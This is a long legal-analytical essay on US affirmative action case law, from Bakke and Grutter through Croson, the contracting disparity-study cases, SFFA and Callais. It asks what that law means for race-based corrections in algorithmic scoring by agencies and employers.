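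The incentive not to state the weight was much stronger. Michigan's two programs pursued the same goal, and the one that published a number lost in court. At trial, the law school's officials were careful not to state a weight. According to the Court's account of the testimony, which FindLaw reproduces, one admissions director said that no number, percentage or range amounted to a critical mass. The dean said that race played no role for some applicants and could be "determinative" for others. A university lawyer who read both decisions would have advised against a points table.

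The same opinions tolerated a lot of measurement, and in places required it. At the height of the season, the law school's admissions director frequently consulted "daily reports" on the racial makeup of the incoming class. The Supreme Court accepted this because the admissions officers testified, without contradiction, that they never changed the weight of race in response to the reports, and it said that "some attention to numbers" did not turn a flexible system into a quota. It also suggested periodic reviews of whether preferences were still necessary, which a university could not carry out without data on its students' race.

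The University of Texas at Austin began considering race only after a year-long study found that its race-blind policy was not producing the educational benefits of diversity. In upholding the program, the Supreme Court told the university to keep evaluating its data and to make sure race played no greater role than necessary. The Court's closing instruction, quoted in the Illinois State Bar Association's *SCOTUS upholds affirmative action program at University of Texas at Austin*, comes close to ordering an audit. It tells the university to use its data "to scrutinize the fairness of its admissions program" and to identify the program's negative effects as well as its positive ones.

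Scholars disagreed about how strict the order was. Kimberly Jenkins Robinson saw a "demanding evidentiary burden" that might discourage universities from considering race. *The Future of Affirmative Action*, a reply in the Harvard Law Review, expressed doubt that the standard had changed much since *Grutter*. Justice Alito complained in his *Fisher* dissent that the majority let administrators assert the need for racial preferences without proving it. None of them thought that a university could improve its legal position by collecting less data.

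Ho and Xiang's stronger claim has some support, because data on race can help a university's opponents. The plaintiff's statistician in *Grutter* built his case from the law school's own admissions records, and the dissenters cited admissions figures as proof that the school was balancing its class by race. A cautious university might prefer not to have produced an internal report analyzing such data. But the raw records exist anyway, and a plaintiff can obtain them and do the analysis herself.

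Universities had good reason to count their minority students but little reason to investigate whether they had discriminated against them. They could justify a preference on diversity grounds without finding past wrongdoing, and such a finding could have embarrassed them or exposed them to lawsuits. Michigan never relied on a remedial justification in *Gratz*, and the professor who had chaired the committee behind the law school's policy testified that it did not aim to remedy past discrimination. The diversity cases therefore discouraged one kind of measurement, an inquiry into the institution's own responsibility. This is a narrower claim than saying that they encouraged blindness to bias, since an ordinary fairness audit need not establish who caused the differences it finds.

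*Bakke* gave universities a small incentive to test the accuracy of their admissions formulas. Powell's footnote on correcting "established inaccuracies" in predicting academic performance did not help Davis, because nothing in the record suggested that its tests or grades were biased against minority applicants. He added that a school trying only to predict performance accurately would have no reason to reserve a fixed number of seats. A school that had studied its tests and found such a bias would have had a much better argument than Davis did.

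### Why software cannot meet the admissions standard

A program scores applications by following a rule, so anyone who can run it can measure how much race contributes. If an applicant scores 76, but 71 when only the race on her application is changed, race was worth five points to her. Nobody can run this test on an admissions officer, who may not know how much race mattered and cannot read the same file afresh. This is why Ho and Xiang say that any preference in an algorithm is "inherently quantifiable", and why they find the diversity cases, usually considered the permissive ones, more restrictive for software than the contracting cases.

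A sophisticated model could add five points for race in one file, one in another and none in a third, depending on the rest of the application, rather than giving everyone the same bonus. That is closer to Harvard's plan than to Michigan's table, and a university could have argued that it cured the main defect in *Gratz*. The argument has some force, but O'Connor, in her separate opinion in *Gratz*, also objected to "automatic, predetermined point allocations", and a trained model's treatment of race is fixed before any application arrives. Harvard's committee, by contrast, could reconsider what the class needed as it filled up, and could respond to a quality that no one had thought to list. A language model that reads whole essays can also respond to unexpected qualities, but an auditor can still change the race in the file and measure how the result changes.

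Ho and Xiang slightly overstate the incompatibility, because *Fisher* allowed Texas to include race in a numerical score, combine that score with others and apply a cutoff. A simple program could have done everything after the reader wrote down a number from 1 to 6, but software could not have replaced the reader, who considered race in the context of an applicant's life story and did not have to say how much it had counted.

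Ho and Xiang point out that adding a human reviewer to an automated system does not solve the problem. The reviewer could adjust the algorithm's predictions for race in her head, and a court might then treat the result as individualized. But the bias would remain in the model, no one could tell whether the reviewer's adjustments were the right size, and the correction that an engineer can specify and test would still be unlawful.

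Ho and Xiang suggest that the Michigan cases, taken to an extreme, may imply a "right to a human decision", but such a right would apply only where race counts in the decision. Texas admitted most of its freshmen by class rank, without anyone evaluating them individually, and the Court did not object. This limit makes little practical difference for bias correction, because race counts in exactly the step that the engineer wants to automate.

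### How to check a preference with no stated size

Ayres and Foster say in *Don't Tell, Don't Ask* that a central meaning of narrow tailoring is that the government must use the smallest racial preference that achieves its compelling interest. If the Court was going to uphold only one of Michigan's programs, they write, one might have expected it to choose the one with smaller preferences, other things being equal. Instead, the Court asked whether each applicant had received individual consideration, which in their view changed what narrow tailoring means.

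A court can easily check whether a points system gives race more weight than necessary. If a college adds 20 points for minority applicants and ends up with a class that is 12 percent minority, the court can ask for last year's applications, rerun them with 10 points and see whether the share falls to 11 percent or to 6. If the share is still 11 percent, the college will have trouble explaining why it needs 20 points. The court can't run this test when the college states no weight. This is Ho and Xiang's main reason for calling the admissions cases incoherent. They ask how anyone can ensure that a plan is the least restrictive one "without some formalization of the weight placed on race".

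At the *Grutter* trial, experts for both sides analyzed how race affected admissions. The plaintiff's expert, Kinley Larntz, grouped applicants by grades and test scores and compared admission rates by race within each group. He found "an extremely large allowance" for some minority groups, though he conceded that race was not the predominant factor. The law school's expert, Stephen Raudenbush, estimated that if the school had ignored race in 2000, it would have admitted 10 percent of underrepresented minority applicants instead of 35 percent, and their share of the entering class would have been 4 percent instead of 14.5 percent.

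So outsiders can estimate the effect of an unstated preference, but it took two statisticians and a 15-day trial. Raudenbush compared the actual policy only with one that gave race no weight, so his estimate does not show whether half the preference would have been enough. The judge could not have determined that anyway, because the law school had never said how many students made a critical mass. In *Bucking Grutter*, Terrell (2022) accepts the theory behind critical mass but calls the Court's treatment of the evidence "slapdash" and the concept "too illusory to be a useful doctrinal tool".

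Justice Souter, dissenting in *Gratz*, saw nothing wrong with giving race a stated value, since the law school's "plus" must have had some value too. He considered class-rank plans like the one in Texas constitutional, but criticized them as just as race-conscious as points and less honest about it. In his view, equal protection should not reward universities that "hide the ball". Justice Ginsburg predicted that universities that could not consider race openly would pursue the same numbers through "winks, nods, and disguises". The majority answered that she was proposing to change the Constitution to suit universities that might violate it. That is a fair reply to her prediction, but it does not explain how a judge should check the size of an unstated preference.

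### The case for individual treatment and unstated weights

Part of the Court's objection to points was that they limited individual consideration, a concern separate from candor. Under Michigan's table, the best high school leader in the country could earn only 5 points for leadership, while another applicant received 20 for race alone. Powell thought that an applicant who loses the last place to someone with a "plus" has no complaint if the school has weighed everything he had to offer. If the value lies in being considered as an individual, a formula that reaches the same result on average does not provide it. Souter answered that a points system also considers each applicant's qualities, and that white applicants could earn 20 points for athletics or economic disadvantage. But the table still capped how much an applicant could gain from unusual qualities.

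This argument is strongest where the decision-maker wants to assess each applicant as a whole person, as a college does. It is weaker for a lender or a benefits office, which already applies the same formula to everyone. If the law forbade any correction for race, these institutions would keep using the formula uncorrected, and applicants still would not get individual consideration.

Ho and Xiang also consider a defense of secrecy based on what they call the antibalkanization view, that government should avoid increasing resentment between racial groups. If a university publishes a 20-point bonus, every white applicant who missed by fewer than 20 points can blame it, whereas no individual can tell whether he lost a place because of race if the weight is unknown. The same concern may explain *Ricci*, where the white firefighters were the "visible victims" of the city's decision. Powell expressed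 a version of this concern in *Bakke*, writing that the public would see the Davis program as inherently unfair and that justice must "satisfy the appearance of justice".

The theory is plausible, but the plaintiffs in these cases fit it poorly. Barbara Grutter sued even though she could not have known how much the consideration of race had hurt her chances. Abigail Fisher blamed the consideration of race for her rejection by Texas, although the Court found that the guarantee for top-ranked students, which she did not challenge, had affected her chances more. When applicants don't know how much weight race carried, some feel no grievance, but others imagine a larger one than the facts support. Ho and Xiang raise a different objection, that concern about resentment cannot explain why courts have allowed open numerical targets in public contracting. Hiding the weight also prevents minority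 students who would have been admitted without any preference from proving it.

### *Students for Fair Admissions* and goals no one can measure

The Supreme Court rejected diversity as a justification for racial preferences in university admissions in *Students for Fair Admissions* (2023), though it did not formally overrule *Grutter*. Harvard said it wanted to train future leaders, prepare graduates for a pluralistic society and produce new knowledge from diverse outlooks. The University of North Carolina's aims included promoting a robust exchange of ideas and breaking down stereotypes. Chief Justice Roberts called such goals commendable but "not sufficiently coherent for purposes of strict scrutiny". A court cannot measure whether leaders are adequately trained or an exchange of ideas is robust, so it cannot know when the universities have reached their goals and the preferences should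 stop.

Roberts contrasted this with remedies for discrimination. A court can ask whether a race-based benefit makes the victims of an employer's discrimination whole, or whether a segregated district's current distribution of students matches the one that would have existed without the violation. These questions are difficult but answerable. The inability to measure diversity was only one of the grounds for the decision. The Court also found the universities' racial categories too crude for their stated purposes, citing an "Asian" category that did not distinguish South Asian from East Asian students, and it objected that the programs had no end point.

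Powell was willing to presume that universities acted in good faith. In 2023, Roberts summarized the universities' defense as "trust us" and rejected it. On this point the Court came to agree with the critics of *Grutter*, who had said that judges could not review a preference of unknown size in pursuit of an undefined goal. But Souter and Ginsburg had wanted universities to state openly how much weight they gave race, whereas the Court told universities to stop giving it any.

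The ruling also makes the claim about measurement somewhat stronger than it was in 2020. In *Grutter*, the minority share of each class had ranged from 13.5 to 20.1 percent over several years, and the Court took this variation as a sign that there was no quota. In 2023, the Court noted that Black students made up 10.0 to 11.7 percent of those Harvard admitted for the classes of 2009 to 2018, and it treated Harvard's close attention to such figures as evidence of racial balancing. The decision shows that monitoring results can count against an institution that also uses race to change them, though it does not forbid a university to record its students' race.

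An agency today cannot use the diversity cases at all, so Ho and Xiang's comparison no longer describes a choice. Most agencies never could use them, because Powell had tied the diversity interest to academic freedom and, as Ho and Xiang acknowledged, the Court accepted it only in higher education. For agencies such as public lenders and parole boards, the danger of the admissions cases was that a judge would liken a racial adjustment in a model to Michigan's 20 points and strike it down.

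That danger has grown, because a judge no longer has to decide whether the adjustment is mechanical or flexible. The advantage of the contracting cases has also changed. In 2020, Ho and Xiang emphasized that those cases tolerate numerical remedies. After 2023, it matters more that a remedy has a goal a court can measure. An agency that corrects its software to be "more inclusive" has given a reason as vague as Harvard's, even if its engineers can state the size of the correction precisely.

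## The contracting cases and the evidence they demand

The third premise, that a government can defend a numerical remedy in contracting if it proves the need for one, fairly describes the doctrine before 2023, but few governments managed to prove that need. According to National Academies guidelines for state transportation departments, in the nearly 15 years after *Croson* federal courts struck down almost every local program for lack of evidence, and often for poorly tailored remedies as well.

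### Whose discrimination counts

The standard of proof comes from a dispute over teachers' jobs. The school board in Jackson, Michigan, agreed with the teachers' union to lay off teachers by seniority, except that minority teachers could not make up a larger share of those laid off than of the staff. White teachers later lost their jobs while minority teachers with less seniority kept theirs. Two lower courts upheld the arrangement, reasoning that minority students needed role models to offset discrimination in society.

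In *Wygant v. Jackson Board of Education* (1986), a majority of the US Supreme Court voted to strike down the layoff rule. Justice Powell, writing for four justices on this point, kept to his view in *Bakke* that societal discrimination was too vague to justify a racial remedy. A government could act only on identified discrimination, meaning discrimination specified by actor, place and scope, and Powell thought the actor had to be the school board itself. He also rejected comparing the share of minority teachers with the share of minority students, because a district with few Black students could use that comparison to excuse hiring few Black teachers. He thought the share of minority teachers should be compared with the minority share of qualified teachers in the local labor market.

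Powell required a "strong basis in evidence" for concluding that a remedy was necessary, which is less than proof that the employer broke the law. Justice O'Connor wrote separately that an employer could act before a court, or the employer itself, had formally found a violation. Requiring such a finding would discourage employers from correcting their own violations, when they already risked lawsuits from minority workers if they did nothing and from white workers if they acted. As a benchmark, she suggested a gap between the percentage of qualified Black teachers on staff and their percentage in the labor pool, large enough to support a prima facie case under Title VII, meaning one that wins unless the other side rebuts it.

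The Jackson board was badly placed to meet that standard. It had denied discriminating in two earlier lawsuits, and both courts had blamed the shortage of minority teachers on society at large. Now the board said it could prove its own discrimination if given another chance. Powell called the argument belated and added that an employer could not avoid the factual question by admitting discrimination once the admission became useful. An agency that tells one court its scoring tool is fair may have the same trouble when it tells another court that the tool needs a racial correction.

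### Richmond's 30 percent

In 1977, Congress required that at least 10 percent of a $4 billion public works program go to minority-owned businesses, and the Supreme Court upheld the requirement in *Fullilove v. Klutznick* (1980), largely out of deference to Congress. Richmond followed in 1983 with an ordinance that required prime contractors, the firms that deal directly with the city, to subcontract at least 30 percent of each construction contract's value to minority-owned businesses, which could be located anywhere in the country.

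J.A. Croson Company was the only bidder for a $126,530 job installing toilets and urinals at the city jail. The fixtures made up 75 percent of the price, so Croson could meet the target only by buying them from a minority-owned supplier. One local minority-owned firm was interested. A distributor that had already quoted Croson a price refused to quote one to the firm, and a manufacturer's agent, who did not know the firm, wanted a credit check that would take at least 30 days. When the firm finally made an offer, it was about $6,200 more than Croson had allowed for the fixtures. The city refused to waive the target or raise the contract price and decided to seek new bids. Weak business connections and the slow credit check had clearly hurt the firm, but nobody had investigated whether discrimination had caused these problems.

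In *City of Richmond v. J. A. Croson Co.* (1989), the US Supreme Court ruled 6–3 against the city. Justice O'Connor examined the five facts the trial judge had relied on and found that even together they did not amount to a strong basis in evidence.

| Richmond's evidence | O'Connor's objection |
|---|---|
| The ordinance called itself remedial | A government's statement of good purpose deserves little or no weight |
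| Supporters, including a council member who had practiced law there since 1961, said that discrimination was widespread in the industry | They gave conclusions and no particulars about Richmond |
| Minority firms received 0.67 percent of prime contracts in a city that was 50 percent Black | Construction takes special qualifications, so the comparison should be with qualified firms |
| Local contractors' associations had almost no minority members | The city did not know how many minority firms were eligible to join |
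| Congress had found discrimination in construction nationwide | Congress had allowed waivers because the problem varied from market to market |

Richmond did not know how many qualified minority-owned firms were in the market or how much city money those firms already received as subcontractors. The city manager had put overall minority participation in city contracts at 7 to 8 percent. That figure would show no gap if minority-owned firms made up 8 percent of qualified firms, but a large one if they made up 25 percent. Richmond had also banned discrimination by its contractors since 1975 but could not point to any violations. It had no evidence of discrimination against several of the groups its program covered, such as Aleuts, who may never have lived in the city.

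O'Connor wrote that a city could act if it had itself discriminated or if it had become a "passive participant" in racial exclusion by the local construction industry. The appeals court had read *Wygant* to require Richmond to prove the first. Suppose a city's ten largest builders refuse to hire Black-owned subcontractors, and the city keeps giving those builders work. Taxpayers are then financing the exclusion, and the city has a compelling interest in ending it.

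Only two other justices joined that part of O'Connor's opinion, but a majority joined a passage allowing governments to act on evidence that "their own spending practices are exacerbating a pattern of prior discrimination" if they identify the discrimination with some specificity. Lower courts later treated passive participation as settled law. Justice Scalia wanted a much narrower rule, under which a state could use race only to dismantle its own system of unlawful racial classification.

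O'Connor also treated racial preferences as a last resort that might be necessary only "in the extreme case." A city that found discrimination could punish the firms responsible and compensate their victims. Even without such a finding, it could simplify bidding, train small-business owners of every race or relax its bonding rules. (A bond is a guarantee, usually from an insurer, that the contractor will finish the work.)

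*Adarand* (1995) extended strict scrutiny to federal programs. The case began when a Colorado highway contractor passed over Adarand Constructors' low bid for guardrail work because the federal government paid a bonus for hiring "disadvantaged" subcontractors and presumed that minority owners were disadvantaged. The Supreme Court sent the case back for lower courts to apply the stricter test, without striking down the program, and Justice O'Connor wrote that the test was not always "fatal in fact". In 2000, a federal appeals court upheld a revised version of the program under that test, and other appeals courts later did the same.

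### How a disparity study works

After *Croson*, dozens of governments hired consultants to find the numbers that Richmond had lacked. A disparity study compares minority-owned firms' share of contract money with their share of the firms able to do the work:

disparity index = (share of contract dollars ÷ share of able firms) × 100

In a hypothetical city, 1,000 firms can do the work, and 200 of them, or 20 percent, are minority-owned. These 200 firms receive $9 million of the $100 million the city spends, or 9 percent. The index is 9 ÷ 20 × 100 = 45. An index of 100 would mean that they received $20 million, in proportion to their share of the firms. Courts have generally treated an index below 80 as a sign of discrimination. This threshold resembles a federal guideline on hiring, under which a group's selection rate is suspect if it is less than four-fifths of the highest group's rate.

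A low index can also arise by chance. Suppose the city awarded 100 contracts of $1 million each, and every able firm had the same chance at each one. Minority-owned firms would win 20 on average, with a standard deviation of 4. Winning only 9 is 2.75 standard deviations below average, and consultants usually regard a gap of about two as too large to attribute to chance. If the city had awarded ten contracts of $10 million each and minority-owned firms had won one, the index would be 50, nearly as low. But the gap would be only 0.8 standard deviations, which chance could easily explain.

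Most of the argument in court is about which firms count as able. In the table, the minority-owned firms always receive $9 million.

| Who counts as able | Minority share | Index |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone who lives in the city | 50% | 18 |
| All 1,000 firms in the trade | 20% | 45 |
| The 600 firms the city has approved for public work | 12% | 75 |
| The 400 firms that have recently bid | 10% | 90 |
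| Recent bidders, weighted by the size of job they can handle | 9% | 100 |

*Croson* ruled out the top row. Challengers favor the narrower counts in the bottom rows, arguing that a firm with three employees is too small to build a bridge and that a firm has to bid to win a contract. But if banks and insurers turn minority owners away, their firms stay small and never get approved, so leaving them out treats the effects of discrimination as a lack of ability. The narrower counts also omit owners who gave up bidding after years of unanswered calls. The National Academies guidelines cite a federal judge in New York who refused to read *Croson* as requiring the narrowest count, since Richmond had lost for counting its whole population.

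Consultants therefore add a regression, a statistical method for comparing firms that are alike in other respects. They might compare firms of the same age and size whose owners have similar education and experience, and estimate how much less the minority-owned ones earn. If a large difference remains, experience and size probably do not explain it. The choice of variables can mislead in either direction. Adjusting for the number of employees hides discrimination that kept a firm small. Leaving out the owner's savings can make an ordinary shortage of capital look like discrimination.

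Neither an index nor a regression shows what contractors did, so studies also collect testimony from business owners. Some courts require it, including the Fourth Circuit, which requires "significant anecdotal evidence" alongside the statistics. Testimony is not enough without good statistics.

### North Carolina and the Defense Department

In 2002, North Carolina asked for bids to relocate a road and set goals of giving 10 percent of the work to minority-owned subcontractors and 5 percent to women-owned ones. H.B. Rowe Company, owned by a white man, made the lowest bid but included no minority-owned subcontractors. The state gave the job to a slightly higher bidder that had included some, and Rowe sued. In *H.B. Rowe v. Tippett* (2010), the Fourth Circuit upheld the program for African American and Native American subcontractors but rejected its use for Hispanic Americans, Asian Americans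 and women.

The state had commissioned three studies of its road-building industry. The latest, from 2004, covered five years of subcontracts and counted 1,708 available firms. All four minority groups had an index below 80. For African American firms, the gap was about four standard deviations. For Native American firms it was 1.4, short of the usual threshold, but the judges accepted it in light of the other evidence. Only nine of the available firms had Hispanic American owners and only seven had Asian American owners, so the court thought their shortfalls might be due to chance. Firms owned by women received more than their expected share, and the program's preference for them failed even though courts apply a less strict test to preferences by sex.

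Rowe answered the main statistic with a count of firms. African American firms were 16.45 percent of those available and 14.9 percent of those that got work, an index of 91. The state replied that a count of firms did not show how little each one earned. The average subcontract was worth $111,106 for minority-owned firms and $272,829 for firms owned by white men, and the state had evidence that prime contractors gave minority-owned firms small jobs to satisfy the goals. In a regression based on a survey of 627 firms, African American ownership lowered a firm's revenue more than any other factor the consultants measured.

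The testimony described a "good old boy network". One Black business owner said that prime contractors called the friends they went deer hunting with. More than half of the African American owners surveyed believed the network shut them out, compared with 17 percent of white male owners. Nearly half of the white men agreed it existed. Favoring friends is not necessarily racial discrimination, but most Black and Native American owners also said that prime contractors held them to higher standards and changed their bidding when no goal applied. However, 75 percent of the African American owners rated their experiences with prime contractors as good or excellent. The court took this to mean that prime contractors treated them well once they had the work, which did not rebut their complaint about getting it.

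The state had also suspended the program from 1991 to 1993, which created a rough experiment. Subcontract dollars for firms owned by minorities and women fell by 37.7 percent between 1991 and 1992. The National Academies reported much steeper falls elsewhere, including 93 percent in Richmond within a year and 97 percent in Philadelphia. Such figures are ambiguous. If a preference had raised the favored firms' share of the work above their share of able firms, ending it would reduce their share of the work even in a fair market. In North Carolina, minority-owned firms' share of the work was still below their share of able firms years after the program resumed, so the court had better reason to suspect discrimination.

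The Defense Department's program was much broader. It aimed to give 5 percent of the department's contract dollars to small disadvantaged businesses, and it presumed that members of certain minority groups were socially disadvantaged. To reach the goal, officials could add 10 percent to everyone else's bids before comparing prices. Rothe Development Corporation, owned by a white woman, bid $5.57 million for computer work at an Air Force base in Mississippi. A firm owned by a Korean American couple bid $5.75 million. The 10 percent adjustment raised Rothe's bid to $6.1 million, so the Air Force chose the other firm.

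In *Rothe Development Corporation v. Department of Defense* (2008), the Federal Circuit held the program unconstitutional because Congress lacked a strong basis in evidence when it renewed the law in 2006. By then, the department had been meeting its goal without the price adjustment, which it had suspended every year since 1999. The court had ruled earlier in the same case that evidence gathered after a renewal could not justify that renewal.

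The government relied mainly on six state and local disparity studies. The Congressional Research Service's *Rothe Development Corporation v. Department of Defense*, a 2011 report on the ruling, describes their defects. Two of the studies counted unqualified firms as available, and five ignored differences in how much work firms could handle. Together they covered six of the country's more than 3,000 counties and similar areas. Members of Congress had mentioned them in only two floor speeches. None of the testimony described discrimination by the Defense Department in awarding a prime contract. According to La Noue, a political scientist who testified for Rothe, the Clinton administration had tried to build a stronger record in 1996 by ordering a Commerce Department study and an Urban Institute review of existing local studies.

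The two programs differed most in how closely the evidence matched the remedy. North Carolina studied its own road subcontractors and, after rewriting its law in 2006, limited help to the groups the study identified. Congress used studies of a few local markets to support a preference in every defense industry in every state. North Carolina's evidence also concerned subcontracts, more than 90 percent of which were worth $500,000 or less, so a firm's size mattered less than it would for a large prime contract.

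The courts also disagreed about which side doubts about the data should count against. La Noue was the challenger's expert in North Carolina too, and argued that the state should have counted firms that had bid. He conceded that the state did not keep such data, and the Fourth Circuit held the lack of a better measure against Rowe, the challenger. In *Rothe*, the court held similar doubts about availability against the government. Courts agree that no formula determines how much evidence is enough, so an agency with a respectable study still cannot be confident of winning.

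### The numbers that courts allowed

A set-aside reserves part of the money, and a price adjustment changes the bids. A contractor that misses a goal is usually excused if it made a good-faith effort to reach it.

Ho and Xiang call contracting "the rare domain where the Court has permitted different thresholds by racial group", but the Supreme Court has not upheld a racial preference in contracting since it began applying strict scrutiny to such preferences. It approved the 10 percent set-aside before then, under a more deferential test. *Rothe* is weak support as well. The price adjustment in that case does closely resemble a separate cutoff, since adding 10 percent to Rothe's bid had the same effect as holding the company to a stricter standard. Ho and Xiang are right that the judges did not object to the adjustment as a method. But the judges found no compelling interest, so they did not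 need to decide whether the method was narrowly tailored.

*Croson* also has more in common with the admissions cases than Ho and Xiang suggest. O'Connor called Richmond's 30 percent requirement a "rigid numerical quota". She preferred programs that considered firms individually, and objected that Richmond never asked whether a particular firm had suffered from discrimination. The city's only reason for not asking was convenience. She found that insufficient, as the Court later did when Michigan gave the same reason for its admissions points.

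North Carolina's goals survived in court partly because they were flexible. Officials set each project's goal according to which certified firms nearby could do the work, and they set it at zero on about 10 percent of projects. Contractors that missed a goal could submit evidence of a good-faith effort, and the state rejected only 13 of 878 such submissions. Contractors never had to accept a higher bid or an unqualified firm. The law required a new study every five years and expired unless legislators renewed it. Contracting law therefore did not forbid numbers, as the third premise holds. But the numbers courts were most willing to uphold were targets that people could miss, while a cutoff in software applies to everyone unless its designers build in exceptions.

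### Voluntary plans by employers

Employment law has a more forgiving version of the same idea. In *Steelworkers v. Weber* (1979), a private company and a union reserved half the places in a training program for Black workers until the share of Black craft workers matched the Black share of the local labor force. Fewer than 2 percent of the plant's craft workers were Black, compared with 39 percent of the local labor force. The Supreme Court held that Title VII allowed the plan. According to the reference publisher EBSCO, such a program must be voluntary, temporary and part of an overall plan, must aim to remedy imbalances that arose from discrimination, and must not trammel the interests of others.

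*Johnson v. Transportation Agency* (1987) applied this reasoning to a California county that considered sex in choosing a road dispatcher. The county promoted a woman who had scored 73 in her interview over a man who had scored 75. None of the agency's 238 skilled craft workers was a woman. The Court upheld the promotion because the absence of women was a "manifest imbalance". An imbalance can meet that standard without being large enough to suggest that the employer itself discriminated. For skilled jobs, courts compare the employer's workforce with people who have the required skills, much as a disparity study counts only firms able to do the work.

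The man had sued only under Title VII, so the Court did not decide whether the county had met the constitutional standard. Powell had similarly noted in *Wygant* that *Weber* raised no equal protection claim because it involved a private company's plan. A public employer that uses race therefore needs the stronger evidence that the Constitution requires, even if Title VII would allow its plan on weaker evidence.

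Jason Bent's defense of fairness constraints as voluntary affirmative action builds on these cases. Suppose 20 percent of a region's qualified technicians are Black, compared with 6 percent of a private company's technicians. The company adopts a written plan under which its résumé-screening model must advance qualified Black and white applicants at similar rates. The plan ends after three years, or sooner if the imbalance disappears. No one loses a job, and white applicants can still compete for every opening.

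Such a plan fits *Weber* and *Johnson* fairly well, and the company does not have to trace the imbalance to its own past conduct. A fairness constraint that a software vendor leaves on for all its customers fits much less well, because it has no end date and is not tied to an imbalance at a particular company. Bent's argument also has to overcome the ban on adjusting employment test scores by race, and *Ricci* too if a judge regards the constraint as a way of changing results after the fact. The argument does not help a lender or a benefits office, because *Weber* and *Johnson* concern employment.

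### What carries over to software

A public agency that scores applications can often calculate a disparity more easily than a city can, because it normally has a record of everyone it turned down, while cities rarely know which subcontractors nobody called. The invented lender had 1,000 applicants in each of two groups. Group B made up half of the applicants and received 30 percent of the approvals, an index of 60. Counting only people who would repay, group B made up 38 percent of the applicants and 28 percent of those approved, an index of 73. Both indexes are below 80, but a challenger will attack the lender's estimate of who would have repaid, just as contractors attack a count of firms able to do the work.

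The dispute about capacity also arises in lending. A low credit score may accurately predict default and still reflect a bank's earlier refusal to lend. A lender that treats the score as a neutral measure of ability may mistake the effects of discrimination for a lack of ability.

The requirement to size and review a remedy suits software well. Engineers can calculate how large a correction would close a measured gap, test a smaller one on past applications, and reduce the correction as the gap shrinks. They can also limit it to groups for which the evidence is strong, although a small group may have too few applicants to judge the strength of the evidence. The timing rule in *Rothe* is harder to apply to software. An agency should finish its audit before it adopts a correction, and if it retrains the model every month, a challenger could argue that each version needs new evidence.

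Evidence from other jurisdictions is less useful. O'Connor refused to let cities rely on one another's findings of discrimination, so an agency may not be able to rely on another state's audit of the same product. The agency has a better argument for doing so than Richmond did, because identical software gives identical scores to identical applications. But applicants differ from state to state, so the gap between groups may differ too.

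The passive participant doctrine could help an agency whose vendor discriminates, because the agency pays the vendor with public money. It is harder to apply when the vendor has only trained its model on records from other companies that discriminated, since the agency may never have paid those companies.

The step from a gap to discrimination is the hardest part of these cases to apply to algorithms. Contractors choose their subcontractors, so when Black-owned firms get much less work than similar firms, a judge can infer that some contractors are excluding them. A model that applies one formula to everyone can produce the same gap without anyone intending to exclude them. Testimony is unlikely to show whether there was discrimination, since a rejected applicant rarely knows how the software produced the result. North Carolina's business owners could describe phone calls that went to other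 people, but an agency would have to find comparable evidence in the training data, the choice of what to predict, or its own past decisions.

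## What the Supreme Court left of the remedial argument in 2023 and 2026

In 2023 and again in 2026, the Supreme Court restated when a government may use race as a remedy. Both times it drew on the contracting cases and left some room for remedial programs. But in July 2026 a federal judge relied on both statements to strike down Houston's contracting program, although the city had commissioned the kind of disparity study that governments have used since *Croson*.

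### From *Croson* to *Callais*

In its 2023 ruling against Harvard, the Supreme Court listed two compelling interests. Only one of them, remedying "specific, identified instances of past discrimination" that violated the Constitution or a statute, could justify correcting an algorithm. Harvard and the University of North Carolina had defended their programs on grounds of diversity, so the Court had no remedial program to which it could apply that wording. In *Louisiana v. Callais* (2026), the Court based its test for racial remedies on this remedial interest.

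The requirement of a legal violation was not new. In *Croson*, Justice O'Connor had already objected that Richmond had nothing close to a prima facie case that anyone in its construction industry had broken the law. Private builders can violate federal law by discriminating, because a civil rights statute from 1866 forbids racial discrimination in private contracts. The phrase "specific, identified instances" was stricter, but it left open whether a government needs a formal finding of a violation, as Powell had written in *Bakke*, or only strong evidence, as O'Connor thought in *Wygant*.

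*Callais* grew out of a dispute over Louisiana's congressional districts. A federal judge held that the state's map probably violated section 2 of the Voting Rights Act, which entitles minority voters to the same opportunity as others to elect the candidates they choose. The state then drew a second majority-Black district, some 250 miles long, and a different group of voters sued. The Court ruled 6–3 that the new map was an unconstitutional racial gerrymander. Before turning to the Voting Rights Act, Justice Alito set out two general conditions for a racial remedy:

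1. The government must identify the specific instances of past discrimination that it aims to remedy, and use them to determine "the precise scope of the injury".
2. It must then have a strong basis in evidence for concluding that its remedy is necessary.

A government has no compelling interest, he added, in remedying past discrimination across an industry or region, or the effects of societal discrimination.

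Alito took the conditions from *Shaw v. Hunt*, a 1996 case about a congressional district in North Carolina. *Shaw* had taken the requirement of identified discrimination from *Croson* and the strong-basis requirement from *Wygant*. A judge who applies *Callais* to a racial remedy in any field is therefore using a test that comes from cases about a city's construction contracts and a school board's layoffs. Alito's version is stricter than the original, though he did not present it as a change.

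| | *Shaw* (1996) | *Callais* (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination that counts | Past or present, "public or private" | Past discrimination that violated the Constitution or a statute |
| How precisely the government must identify it | "With some specificity" | By its "specific instances" |
| Strong basis in evidence | Before the program starts | After the government identifies the instance |

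North Carolina had defended its district with two reports on the state's record of racial discrimination, one by a historian and one by a social scientist. The Court gave the reports little weight because the experts wrote them for the lawsuit, after the legislature had drawn the district. Remedying discrimination also has to be the government's actual purpose. Some North Carolina legislators had mentioned the state's history, but the trial court found that they were too few to account for the district. An agency that corrects its software first and commissions an audit when someone sues would have the same two problems. The Court also applied *Shaw* to Texas in *Bush v. Vera* (1996), where the state's long history of discrimination in elections was not specific enough to justify its racial districts.

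An agency's lawyers can argue that the remedial passage in *Callais* was only background. Louisiana defended its map as compliance with the Voting Rights Act, so the Court did not apply the two conditions to a remedial program.

The Court also held that complying with section 2 of the Voting Rights Act can be a compelling interest, so the list of two compelling interests was not closed. But it first narrowed section 2, so that a state is liable only when the evidence supports a strong inference of intentional discrimination. Louisiana lost because section 2, read this way, had not required the second district. Alito called the state's attempt to satisfy the earlier judge "understandable", but the Court still rejected the map. An agency takes a similar risk when it makes a racial correction because a regulator or a trial judge tells it to.

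Alito also described how a court could infer a racial motive from computer-made maps. If a computer applying a state's own criteria produces many maps with majority-minority districts, and the state cannot give a legitimate reason for choosing a map with none, a court may draw that inference without working out what the legislators were thinking. Challengers may not use race to draw their alternative maps, which must also serve all the state's lawful goals, including partisan ones.

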